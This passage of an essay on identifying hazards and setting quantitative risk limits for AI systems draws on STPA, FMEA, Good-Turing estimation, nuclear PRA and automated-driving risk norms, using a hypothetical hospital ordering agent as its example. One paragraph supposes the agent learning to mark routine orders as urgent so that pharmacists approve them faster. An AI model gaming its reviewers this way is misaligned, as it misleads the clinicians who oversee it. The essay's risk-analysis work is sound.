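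The guidewords help people think of failures they might otherwise skip, including dropped orders. The method needs a clear intention for each step. The hospitals can state one for the order as a whole but not for the calculations inside the network, because nobody designed those. Ziosi and colleagues observe that such methods were developed for bounded, deterministic systems and are hard to apply to general-purpose AI. A team can apply the guideword "more" to the agent's output in a few seconds, but it could never apply it to every message a doctor might type.

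FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP mostly look for something that departs from the design. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) partly for accidents in which every component works as designed. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and draw a *control structure*, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. They then consider four ways in which each instruction could be unsafe:

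- The agent doesn't order gentamicin for a patient who urgently needs it.
- It orders gentamicin for a patient whose kidneys are failing.
- It places the order before the blood results arrive, or too late.
- It ends the course too soon or lets it run too long.

The last steps are to work out how each of these could happen and to write a constraint that prevents it. In one scenario, the agent's developers expect pharmacists to check kidney function, but the pharmacists assume the agent already has, because it displays the blood result beside every order. The patient loses kidney function even though everyone does their job as written. A suitable constraint is that the ordering system must reject gentamicin unless someone has recorded an acceptable kidney result within the last day.

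Analysts normally explain an unsafe instruction by examining the controller's rules and its model of the situation. They can read an ordinary program's rules in its code, but for a trained network they can only say something like "the agent wrongly concluded that the kidneys were healthy", so they have to place the constraint on the software or people around the network. The survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) presents DeepSTPA, an extension for systems with learned components, and mentions another group's hierarchical version of HAZOP for the same purpose.

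### STPA for language-model agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. The researchers start with the people affected, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss. A user values privacy, for example, so one loss is a leak of private information. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why, so private information leaks even though no tool has malfunctioned and no attacker is involved.

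They turn this hazard into a formal rule that private details must not reach people who aren't attending the event. A separate program would intercept each of the agent's tool calls and block it, allow it or ask the user, so enforcement would not depend on the model following the rule. To test this, they described the system in Alloy, a language for modelling software, and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them.

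The proof applies to a simplified description of the agent. Doshi and colleagues still planned to build the program that enforces the rules in real software. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, since the rules would not block an appointment wrongly marked as public.

In the hospitals, a similar rule could block any order for a patient other than the one whose record the agent has just opened. It would stop many wrong-patient orders whether the cause was an abbreviation, a bad update or something nobody had imagined, which is an advantage over a list of causes. However, somebody still has to identify wrong-patient orders as a hazard. Doshi and colleagues also restrict their method to agents with narrow tasks because they find it hard to state precise safety requirements for general-purpose agents.

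*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software in which a language model helps engineers with safety analysis. The control structure includes the model, the checks on its output and the engineer on call. The analysis found that the software might fail to log a call to the model, attribute two documents to different versions of the model, or email a report that still had unresolved errors. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. The hospitals would want to know about similar problems in their own agent, but these are all in the software around the model. Finding them would not reveal that the model had learned to halve doses for patients whose notes came through one make of scanner.

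### How well the lists match what goes wrong

Shebl and colleagues tested FMEA on almost the same task as in the gentamicin example. In 2009, two teams at teaching hospitals in one English health service trust listed the ways that prescribing, giving and monitoring the antibiotics gentamicin and vancomycin could go wrong. The researchers then compared the lists with the trust's incident reports from the previous three years. The teams had listed the kinds of failure involved in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Of the nine incidents they missed, seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein.

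Omitted doses were an "unknown known" in Aven's sense, because the information was already in the trust's database. A consultant who reviewed the lists afterwards also noticed that they left out failures to check for allergies and to record the patient's weight and age. The teams probably needed more varied members, since only 14 of the 70 people invited took part. Reading the incident reports first would have helped them even more.

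The 59 percent success rate is very uncertain. With only 22 incidents, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 77 percent, and staff don't report every incident. Still, the teams knew the drugs and the wards, and people had run this ordinary process for years, so a team is unlikely to do better on a newly trained agent.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared the methods by dividing 21 students into three groups. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA on three different systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of collisions. On average, STPA produced 44 percent of the groups' safety requirements, FMEA 33 percent and fault trees 23 percent. STPA also took longest, at 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. Per minute, STPA produced only about a tenth more requirements than FMEA.

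The researchers call these percentages "recall", which suggests a share of all the requirements that could have been found. But the three figures add up to 100 percent, and the sum would be higher if two methods had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total. So either no two methods found the same requirement, or the figures only show each method's share of the combined output. In both cases, a hazard that all three groups missed would not affect the percentages.

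Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a comparison by Leveson and colleagues, in which STPA found hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the standard aviation process had omitted, especially ones involving software and people. Leveson invented STPA, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The evidence supports using several methods together, but it doesn't show how many hazards all of them would miss.

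### A taxonomy for general-purpose systems

A general-purpose model has no single job whose steps a team could examine. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, therefore search for hazards by looking at the properties of the system and its surroundings. They accept that nobody can enumerate every way AI could cause harm, and aim to sample the possibilities as broadly as they can. Their taxonomy has four main categories:

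- *capabilities*, such as planning or using software tools;
- *domain knowledge* that could enable harm, such as biology or computer security;
- *affordances*, meaning what the system's setting allows it to do, including the tools it can reach and the speed and scale at which it works;
- *impact domains*, which are the parts of people's lives, society and nature where the harm would occur.

The taxonomy divides these categories further, through five levels in all, down to individual hazards. The lowest levels contain only examples, and assessors have to add the hazards that apply to their own system.

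Assessors take one property at a time and imagine it at its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed. When they consider the hospital agent's speed and scale, they might realise that one bad update could change doses in every hospital before any pharmacist noticed. An FMEA of a single gentamicin order could easily miss this, because each wrong order would look like an isolated mistake.

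Wisakanto and colleagues also consider hazards from both incompetence and competence. Misreading "gent" is an example of incompetence. The agent could also learn that pharmacists approve urgent orders faster, and so mark routine orders as urgent, which would be competent behavior that nobody wanted. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competent systems to cause the larger harms, and consider these hazards harder to test for than simple errors.

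Finally, assessors look at how pairs of properties interact. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* names about 60 properties, which make roughly 1,800 pairs and 35,000 groups of three. There are too many groups of three to discuss each one separately, so for combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend collecting threats that people already know or can imagine.

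They openly trade depth for breadth, preferring a rough answer about an important risk to a precise answer about a minor one. That seems sensible for a first search, but they argue for the taxonomy from general principles about how an intelligent system interacts with the world. A comparison with later incidents, like the one in the English hospitals, would be a better test of whether it finds hazards that other methods miss. Ziosi and colleagues pass on a warning that taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness. A team that has worked through all 60 properties may wrongly believe it has found every hazard.

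### The unknown unsafe area

ISO 21448, a car-industry standard published in 2022, explicitly covers hazards that nobody has found yet. Its subject is the *safety of the intended functionality*, meaning the safety of a system in which nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software mistakes a pale lorry for the sky. ISO 26262 would not cover this mistake because it deals with electrical and electronic malfunctions.

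The standard sorts the situations that a vehicle may meet into four areas. The same division works for the hospital agent:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a routine order written out in full | Area 2: two drugs with similar names |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd abbreviation that nobody has tested but the agent reads correctly | Area 3: an input that nobody has tested and the agent handles dangerously |

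Engineers shrink area 2 by improving the system or restricting its use. For example, the hospitals could make doctors pick confusable drugs from a menu. To shrink area 3, engineers have to find the situations in it through analysis, varied tests, long periods of trial use and field reports. Each discovery moves a situation into area 2, where somebody still has to fix it. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria the developers set in advance, but it doesn't require area 3 to be empty.

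The hospitals need to know how likely the next request is to fall into area 3, and how badly such requests turn out. Reading an area's size in the diagram as the number of situations in it can mislead, because one input that doctors type every day matters more than a thousand strange ones that no doctor will ever type. Statistics can help estimate the likelihood, even though nobody can describe the situations.

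### Estimating the chance of something new

The method comes from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It estimates the *missing mass*, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the total probability of everything that has not appeared in a sample. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes a version that counts only items of interest, such as failures.

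Suppose that reviewers check a random sample of 1,000,000 requests and sort the failures into kinds. They find 40 kinds that occur exactly once. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen once and $n$ is the number of requests, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next request shows a new kind of failure is

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{40}{1{,}000{,}000} = 4 \times 10^{-5}$$

or 4 in 100,000. Kinds that occurred twice or two thousand times don't enter into it.

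To see why this works, take one request out of the million and ask whether it contains a kind of failure that none of the others contain. The answer is yes only if that kind occurred once, which is true of 40 requests. If the requests arrived in random order, any of them could have been the last, so the chance that the last one showed something new was 40 in a million. In symbols, if failure kind $i$ has probability $p_i$ and each request shows at most one kind, then on average

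$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the probability that a request shows a kind of failure that is absent from the other $n-1$ requests. The estimate doesn't require knowing the individual probabilities or how many kinds of failure exist, so it avoids the problem that made the division by 100 fail in aviation.

At 10 million requests a day, the result implies about 400 failures a day of kinds that the reviewers had never seen. If staff caught 99 percent of them and one in ten of the rest caused a serious injury, as in the earlier calculation for wrong doses, the rate would be $4 \times 10^{-8}$ serious injuries per request. That is 400 times the hospitals' target of one in ten billion. This estimate is probably too low, since staff are less likely to catch a kind of mistake they have never seen.

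The estimate ignores severity, a serious weakness that the borrowed injury rate exposes. Forty harmless spelling mistakes and forty fatal overdoses would give the same 4 in 100,000. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes weighting each situation by its consequences. This works for situations that are known but rare, such as the falls in the paper's wearable-sensor data, but an analyst cannot assign a weight to a failure that nobody has imagined.

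The answer also depends on how finely the reviewers sort the failures. If they treat every wrong dose as one kind, that kind will have occurred many times and won't count. If they treat wrong doses of each drug as a separate kind, many more kinds will have occurred once. Pal and colleagues show this effect in data about physical activities. When they divided 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, they got 78 categories, and a larger share of the data fell into categories with few examples.

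They also classified 275 hospital admissions by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. About 95 percent of the admissions had a code that appeared fewer than five times. They got the same figure from one of their sensor datasets and consider the match evidence of a general pattern. But they chose how finely to divide both datasets, and a different choice would have given a different percentage. These calculations also used each category's share of the sample as its probability, which gives unseen categories a probability of zero.

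Good-Turing assumes that the requests are independent and that the next ones will come from the same source as the sample. A sample from June contains no failures caused by the clocks going back in October. The estimate would also be worthless if the system moved to a children's hospital, and perhaps if it were retrained. Faults that affect many requests at once can also distort the estimate. If the bad scanner spoils 300 orders in one morning, its failure never counts as a kind seen once, even though it suggests that other such faults may yet occur.

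Reviewers must also be able to recognise a failure. For example, a reviewer who looks only at completed orders will never find orders that were dropped.

Even if all these conditions hold, the estimate is uncertain, because a count of 40 typically varies by about six either way through chance. A guarantee that covers every possible pattern of failures is much weaker. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case average squared error is about $0.61/n$ for $n$ requests. For a million requests, that corresponds to an error of about 78 in 100,000, nearly 20 times the estimate. The hospital's error is probably far smaller, because the worst case involves many different rare events and most of the agent's requests contain no failure.

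The method's lower detection limit is harder to get around. If one kind is seen once in a sample of a million requests, the estimate is one in a million, and the next lower result is zero. Zero would only mean the sample was too small to show anything. To reach one in ten billion, the hospitals would have to review at least ten billion requests, which is every request for 1,000 days, and they would probably have replaced the model before then.

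The Good-Turing estimate is therefore more useful as a warning and a guide to searching than as proof of safety. If one ward supplied only a tenth of the requests but produced 30 of the 40 kinds of hazard seen exactly once, reviewers should spend more time there. The 2012 paper uses the estimate similarly, to decide which source to ask next when looking for new items.

### Incomplete lists in nuclear power

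The nuclear industry has the longest experience of calculating the total risk of a complex system from a list of accidents. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team used event trees, which start from a fault such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safeguard works, and used fault trees to estimate the probability of each branch. After adding up the probabilities of the accident sequences at two American plants, the team estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

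In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the Reactor Safety Study's method but considered its stated margins of error much too narrow. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. It also thought that analysts could never prove a set of event trees and fault trees complete, and could only try to show that whatever they had left out added little to the risk. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable.

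Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team had been right to emphasise small leaks and human error, since the accident began with minor faults and a valve that stuck open. But the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Risk models of the period included operators' failures to take necessary actions but seldom their harmful actions, whereas STPA covers both.

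Fire was another hazard that early analysts underrated. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle when he set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled much of a reactor's emergency cooling. Analysts now model fires in detail, and at some plants fires account for a large part of the estimated risk of core damage.

The NRC's current guidance treats *completeness uncertainty*, the uncertainty from what a model leaves out, as a permanent feature of these models. Some omissions are deliberate, such as when a study covers a reactor at full power but not during refuelling. Others are unknown. To guard against unknown omissions, the NRC relies on several independent layers of protection, safety margins and continued monitoring, and it doesn't base decisions on calculated risk alone.

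Operating experience provides a rough check on the predictions. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total. At the rate predicted in 1975, one meltdown would be expected in that time, but there have been five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

How badly the record fits the estimate depends on how the meltdowns are counted and which rate is used. At the 1975 study's rate, the probability of five or more independent meltdowns would be about 0.4 percent. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, and if they count as a single accident, the probability of three or more accidents is about 8 percent. Many later studies of individual plants gave lower rates. At 2 in 100,000 per year, the probability of three or more accidents would be about 0.8 percent.

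Defenders of the predictions object that the comparison mixes different kinds of reactors, since Chernobyl was a Soviet design unlike the American plants in the study. Many published figures also covered only faults inside the plant, which excludes tsunamis. Operators made changes after each accident, so the old record may overstate today's risk. The United States has had one meltdown at a large power reactor in about 5,000 reactor-years. At the rate predicted in 1975, the probability of at least one was about 22 percent, so the American record doesn't contradict the prediction.

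Critics reply that the count should be higher, because it leaves out partial meltdowns at early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. They also object, with good reason, to excluding Fukushima. If a risk estimate left out large tsunamis and one then destroyed three reactors, the estimate was incomplete, and excluding the accident would hide the error that the comparison is meant to find. The case for excluding Chernobyl is stronger, because the study covered American reactors.

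## Targets placed on harms instead of hazards

A regulator who can't get a complete list of hazards can limit how often each class of harm may happen, whatever causes it. For instance, the hospitals could set a limit of one event per century in which the agent's mistakes kill several patients. An event that killed three patients would count against this limit whether the agent had mixed up two drugs with similar names or failed in a way nobody had imagined.

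The agent handles 3.65 billion requests a year, so the limit comes to

$$\frac{1}{100 \times 3.65 \times 10^{9}} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12}$$

per request. Unlike aviation's limit for each catastrophic condition, this figure doesn't depend on how many hazards there are.

### Why self-driving cars need a different analysis

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) works this idea out in detail for automated driving. It starts from the shortcomings of ISO 26262, the car-industry standard. Under that standard, analysts pair each hazard with each driving situation where it could cause an accident, then write safety goals to cover the dangerous pairs. The number of relevant situations is manageable when a human drives but virtually infinite when the car drives itself, so nobody could show that the analysis was complete.

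The car also influences which situations it meets. Suppose a fault leaves it unable to brake harder than 4 m/s². This is dangerous for a human driver who expects full braking, so analysts would ask how often drivers need to brake harder. But a self-driving car that detects the fault can slow down and leave more distance, so it may almost never need to. Warg and colleagues warn of circular reasoning here, because analysts would base the car's requirements on a frequency that the car's own decisions determine.

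*Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262 does not state the risk acceptance criteria behind its levels A to D. Engineers can therefore follow the standard without knowing how many accidents it would allow.

### The Quantitative Risk Norm

Warg and colleagues begin with outcomes instead. Their *quantitative risk norm* is a set of limits on how often outcomes of each severity may occur. Developers apply it in four steps:

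1. They divide outcomes into severity classes, which the paper calls consequence classes. Its example has three classes for injuries, the worst being death, and three for lesser trouble, such as dented bodywork or a pedestrian who has to jump aside.
2. They give each class a maximum frequency.
3. They sort every possible incident into types, and estimate how often each type leads to each class of outcome.
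4. They give each incident type a maximum frequency, so that every class stays within its limit.

Each maximum frequency from the last step becomes a safety goal. If $f_{j,k}$ is the frequency of outcomes in class $j$ that come from incident type $k$, and $F_j$ is the limit for class $j$, then the $n$ types must satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} f_{j,k} < F_j \quad \text{for every class } j$$

For example, one incident type is a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h. In the paper's made-up figures, 70 percent of these collisions cause light injuries and 30 percent cause moderate ones, so they count toward the limits for both light and moderate injuries. Faster collisions form a separate type because they can also kill. Driving within a metre of someone at more than 10 km/h is another type, even though nobody gets hurt.

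Warg and colleagues want incident types that engineers can design for. Collisions are more dangerous for people with haemophilia, but a separate incident type for these people would be useless, because the car's sensors can't tell who has it.

The main attraction of the norm is an argument that the safety goals are complete:

1. Every possible incident belongs to exactly one type, because the developers define the types that way.
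2. Each type has a maximum frequency.
3. Together, these maximums keep every severity class below its limit.
4. Therefore a car that meets all its safety goals also meets the norm, even if some incidents have causes that nobody foresaw.

Developers can make the first premise true by adding a catch-all type for every other loss. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, explain that this works because the possible kinds of loss don't depend on how a particular car works. After an accident, an investigator can decide which type it belongs to even if nobody predicted it, whereas an entry for "other hazards" would give a hazard analyst nothing to analyse. The catch-all is necessary in practice. For example, the three types that Warg and colleagues work through cover collisions only up to 70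 km/h, so a collision at 80 km/h would belong to none of them.

The third premise depends on the estimated percentages. If slow collisions turned out to cause more moderate injuries than the developers assumed, a car could meet every safety goal and still break the norm. Warg and colleagues say these estimates need good evidence, and that traffic research and national accident databases provide a lot of it. The hospitals would have less evidence for their estimates.

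### A norm for the hospital agent

A norm for the agent might have these limits:

| Severity class | Maximum frequency | Per request |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury or inconvenience | 1,000 a year | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Serious injury, no deaths | One in 2.7 years | $1.0 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| One death | One in 10 years | $2.7 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Two or more deaths | One in 100 years | $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ |

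The developers could then use three incident types. Suppose that 10 percent of wrong treatments cause a serious injury and 1 percent cause a death, while the figures for missing or dangerously late treatments are 5 and 2 percent. For the two middle classes, the yearly budget might be:

| Incident type | Maximum per year | Serious injuries per year | Single deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient gets the wrong treatment | 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
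| A treatment is missing or dangerously late | 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Anything else | Not fixed | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Limit | | 0.365 | 0.10 |

These limits are strict. At the error rates assumed for the agent in the first calculation, patients would get the wrong dose about 36 times a year, which is 18 times the maximum.

The budget also shows that the limit on single deaths matters most. If missing treatments turned out to kill 5 percent of patients instead of 2, single deaths would rise to 0.15 a year. The developers would have to allow fewer than one missing treatment a year to get back under that limit, even though they had never exceeded the limit for serious injuries.

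A wrong dose caused by the unsuspected scanner pattern belongs in the first row with every other wrong dose. The third row is for kinds of incident that nobody expected, such as an agent that cancels the power supply to a ward.

### Dividing a limit among causes

The shares in the table are a budgeting decision, so the developers can change them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that a scenario's share may have to change during development, once engineers know how well the system performs. If the agent turns out to be better at avoiding wrong treatments than late ones, the developers can allow more late treatments and fewer wrong ones, provided every total stays below its limit.

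Warg and colleagues would also put all technical causes under one budget, including worn-out hardware, software mistakes and inadequate sensors. Under ISO 26262, by contrast, a safety goal at level A can depend on thousands of software elements that each inherit level A, and the developers can still claim level A for the whole. If each of 1,000 elements could break the goal by itself at a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the combined rate could be $10^{-6}$ per hour. This approach implicitly relies on designs being simple enough for this not to matter, which Warg and colleagues doubt for automated driving.

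A division may add up correctly and still be unfair, just as a fall in total risk can be unfair. Warg and colleagues give the example of a car that meets its limit on deaths but kills only children, because they are harder to avoid than adults. Separate limits for vulnerable groups would rule this out. The regulator would have to name the groups in advance, but that is easier than naming every hazard.

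### Using the norm to make driving decisions

A norm can also determine how a car drives. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, set limits on collisions with pedestrians, using Swedish injury data and an estimate of the hours people drive:

| Impact speed | Minimum average time between collisions |
|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 hours |
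| 10 to 20 km/h | 1 million hours |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 10 million hours |
| 30 to 40 km/h | 100 million hours |
| Above 40 km/h | 1 billion hours |

In their example, a car on a 70 km/h urban road encounters a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours. If it is travelling at 60 km/h, there is a 5 percent chance that it will still be moving at 10 to 20 km/h when it hits the pedestrian. The average time between such collisions is

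$$\frac{10{,}000}{0.05} = 200{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

The norm requires a million hours, so the car must drive more slowly on that road. To drive at 70 km/h, it would need to reduce the chance of such a collision to 1 percent.

Krook and colleagues then divide the permitted chance of a collision among the parts of the car that sense, plan and act. They propose a machine-checked proof that no collision can happen if each part behaves as specified. The probabilities that the parts break their specifications must then add up to no more than the permitted chance. The proof also assumes a maximum speed for pedestrians, which Krook and colleagues don't try to validate. Someone on an electric scooter might exceed it, so even a correct proof can leave out a hazard.

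A later paper by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, describes how to do this calculation while the car is moving. It considers a car that may have to brake for a jaywalker while another vehicle follows close behind. Braking harder protects the jaywalker but makes a rear-end collision more likely. If nobody is behind, the car can plan to brake harder, so it can travel faster and still meet the norm.

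*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to limits on accidents, injuries and deaths. In simulations of the same two kinds of collision, using several levels of injury risk made the car safer. A real car would have to do this for every kind of loss at once, which is much harder.

### Harms that don't fit the classes

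Applying such a norm to AI systems in general takes four premises:

- Developers can sort all harms into classes.
- Somebody can legitimately set a limit for each class.
- Exposure has a clear definition.
- Investigators can tell which events the system caused.

The "anything else" row gives every incident a type, but some harms still have no class. If the agent sends one patient's psychiatric records to another patient, the incident belongs in that row, but the leak doesn't count against any limit because the hospitals' norm has no class for loss of privacy. A class for "any other harm" would cover every harm, but nobody could choose a sensible maximum for it because it would include both a misprinted letter and the loss of every patient record.

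This is still a smaller problem than listing hazards. People already know most of the ways they can be harmed, and a new model rarely adds to them.

A different problem is that the most severe class, like the one in aviation's table, has no upper bound on deaths. At one event per century, the agent meets its limit whether each event kills two patients (an average of 0.02 deaths a year) or 10,000 (an average of 100 deaths a year). The hospitals could fix this with the kind of frequency-number line that regulators use for industrial accidents. With an exponent of 2, the limit would be once in 10,000 years for events that kill 20 or more people, and once in a million years for events that kill 200 or more.

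Such a line can extend to any number of deaths, but a yearly frequency makes little sense for a catastrophe that could happen only once, such as human extinction. A regulator would instead have to limit the probability that it happens within some period. That target is clear, but nobody could check it against past events.

Some harms are not distinct events. Suppose the agent slightly prefers a less effective antibiotic, and this raises the death rate among a million patients from 2.00 to 2.01 percent. That is 100 extra deaths, but no doctor could tell which ones the agent caused. The hospitals could estimate the extra deaths by comparing similar patients treated with and without the agent, and count the estimate against a yearly limit. For gradual damage to their records, they could set a threshold, such as errors in 1 percent of audited files, and count crossing it as an event. Both methods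 work only for harms that somebody has thought to measure.

### Who may set the limits

Nolte and colleagues distinguish absolute notions of safety, which assume no risk, from relative ones, which include a level of acceptable risk. Any limit above zero is relative, so somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Warg and colleagues leave this decision open and expect it to depend on what society and customers accept and on the state of the art.

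People disagree widely about how safe automated vehicles should be. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a study in which people would tolerate automated cars that were four or five times as safe as human drivers, but broadly accepted them only at 100 times as safe. It also cites a report that popularised the view that 10 percent better is enough to justify deployment. *How safe should automated vehicles be?* (Kröger) proposes a national target value for Switzerland as a basis for discussion.

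The University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* warns that a quantitative criterion may not secure public and legal acceptance when an automated car directly causes an avoidable death. Warg and colleagues concede that it may seem controversial to write down how many people a car may kill per hour of driving, but they reply that current standards already imply such numbers. This seems right, since a regulator who approves a car with some risk of killing people has accepted that risk even if no one has calculated it.

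Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the tolerable risk for a machine-learning system is hard to determine, because nobody can quantify its novel failures the way engineers quantify those of control equipment. But the hospitals don't need to know how the agent might cause deaths to decide how many they would accept. Her objection is stronger against the claim that anyone could check whether the agent stays within that limit.

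Legitimacy is harder to secure as more people use a system. A hospital board can consult its own patients about the agent, but no single body represents everyone a widely used language model might harm.

### Exposure and operating domains

The choice of unit can make a system look safer than it is. If the developers split each of the agent's requests into ten smaller ones, its failure rate per request would fall tenfold, but no patient would be safer. A yearly limit avoids this problem, but the developers still need to know how much people will use the agent and for what.

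Measurements taken before a system enters service may also mislead. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises a case study that estimated how often a car would meet various situations by having experienced human drivers follow a set route. An automated car would drive differently and so meet different situations. Similarly, doctors might write shorter messages once they trust the agent, so requests collected before it arrived would poorly represent the ones it later receives.

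Exposure is much harder to define for a general-purpose model. One request might be for a limerick and another might start a week of work on a hospital's computer network, so a regulator can learn almost nothing about risk by counting requests.

Khlaaf proposes giving each general AI system a defined operating domain, as automated driving already does with its *operational design domain*. She argues that the lack of one has made evaluating the safety of general models intractable, because there are too many applications to consider. She wants developers and deployers to carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and never approve a "generic" vehicle for all purposes.

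Her taxonomy describes a domain under five headings:

- the application, with 17 examples that include law, finance and human health;
- the people involved, from users to those whose data the system processes;
- the points where harm or an attack could enter, such as training data or an interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race;
- assets, such as data and computing equipment.

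This would work well for the hospital agent. The domain could be medication and scheduling on adult wards, with doctors and nurses as users, and the hospitals could test and count requests within that domain.

They would also need to keep the agent inside its domain. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020) describes four strategies for doing this with cars, which carry over to the hospitals. The first is to build a restriction into the agent, for example by giving it no means of ordering chemotherapy. The second is to check conditions before each session, such as whether the user works on an approved ward. The third is to fix conditions in advance, such as which hospitals have access. The fourth is to have the agent's software monitor conditions that can change during use, for example by rejecting an order if the patient turns out to be a child.

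Khlaaf's approach works less well for the company that makes the underlying model. If the company sells access to thousands of businesses, each business can define its own domain, but the company can't foresee all of them. If anyone can download the model, nobody can keep it within any domain. Using a model to help make a weapon falls outside every intended use, so a target that applied only to approved domains would leave out the resulting deaths. For the most severe harms, it makes more sense to limit the yearly total from all uses, and to use domains only for the narrower claims that a hospital or a bank makes about its own system.

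### Attribution, misuse and shared limits

To count harms against a limit, investigators must decide which ones the system caused. If a patient dies because a doctor typed an ambiguous request, the agent misread it and a pharmacist approved the order, all three contributed to the death. The hospitals need a rule in advance, such as counting every death that would not have happened if the agent had acted correctly. Warg and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with what they call induced incidents, in which an automated car causes a collision between other road users.

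Other changes can also hide a system's effects. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with 10 percent fewer deaths than other cars, entirely because the automated cars all have automatic emergency braking. In their example, turning on the computer driver makes the cars more dangerous. Likewise, if a hospital introduced barcode checks along with the agent, injuries might fall even if the agent ordered more wrong doses than the staff used to. To measure the agent's effect, the hospital would have to compare wards that all have barcode checks but differ in whether they use the agent.

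A limit on harms can easily include deliberate misuse, because a patient's death counts the same whether a software fault or a criminal using the agent caused it. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the world from a system, from security, which protects a system from adversaries. But she allows threats to count as a type of hazard, so a safety assessment can include attacks.

Predicting how often misuse will happen is much harder. An input that would occur once in a trillion ordinary requests could arrive every day after somebody publishes it. Developers don't control how many people attack, so they might reasonably ask for a limit on the chance that an attack succeeds. Whoever sets the overall limit would then have to estimate the number of attempts.

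When several developers share one limit, someone also has to divide it among them. Suppose a government accepts one multiple-death event per century from all hospital agents together, and ten developers each handle 3.65 billion requests a year. With equal shares, each developer is allowed one such event per 1,000 years, or $2.7 \times 10^{-13}$ per request. If an eleventh developer enters the market, the others must accept smaller shares. The government could instead set the same rate per request for everyone, but it would have to halve that rate whenever total use doubled. Aviation avoids this problem by setting its limits per flight hour, which allows more accidents as people fly more.

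The developers' expected numbers of events can be added whether or not their failures are independent, but sorting the events into classes is harder. If two agents use the same language model and a fault in it makes each kill one patient on the same morning, each developer will record one death. Only someone who sees both records can recognise a single event with two deaths, so a shared limit needs a shared register of incidents.

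### Meeting a limit on harms

Setting a limit on harms makes it possible to state a target for a system whose hazards haven't been listed, at least where the harms can be counted and somebody has the authority to set the limit. But setting a target doesn't establish whether the system meets it. In the safety argument by Gyllenhammar and colleagues, the classes of loss cover every loss within the operating domain. To show that a car stays within its limits, though, they have to assume that the developers have properly considered every statistically relevant adverse event. They also list correctly estimating the resulting probabilities as an open research problem.

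The hospitals would be in the same position. Their budget allows 0.03 single deaths a year from "anything else", and by definition, nobody can describe the incidents in that row well enough to calculate their frequency from their causes. The developers would need evidence from watching the agent work, but at $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ per request, an acceptable agent would usually go about a century between the events that matter most.

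## What testing can show about a low failure rate

A long run without a failure is evidence that failures are rare, and a longer run is evidence of a lower failure rate. To show that the hospital agent meets its strictest limit, the run would have to last about 300 years.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that each request has the same probability $p$ of causing an event that kills several patients, and that requests are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ requests without such an event is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, a long clean run would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians therefore reject any value of $p$ that would give the clean run less than, say, a 5 percent chance. The values that survive satisfy

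$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05$$

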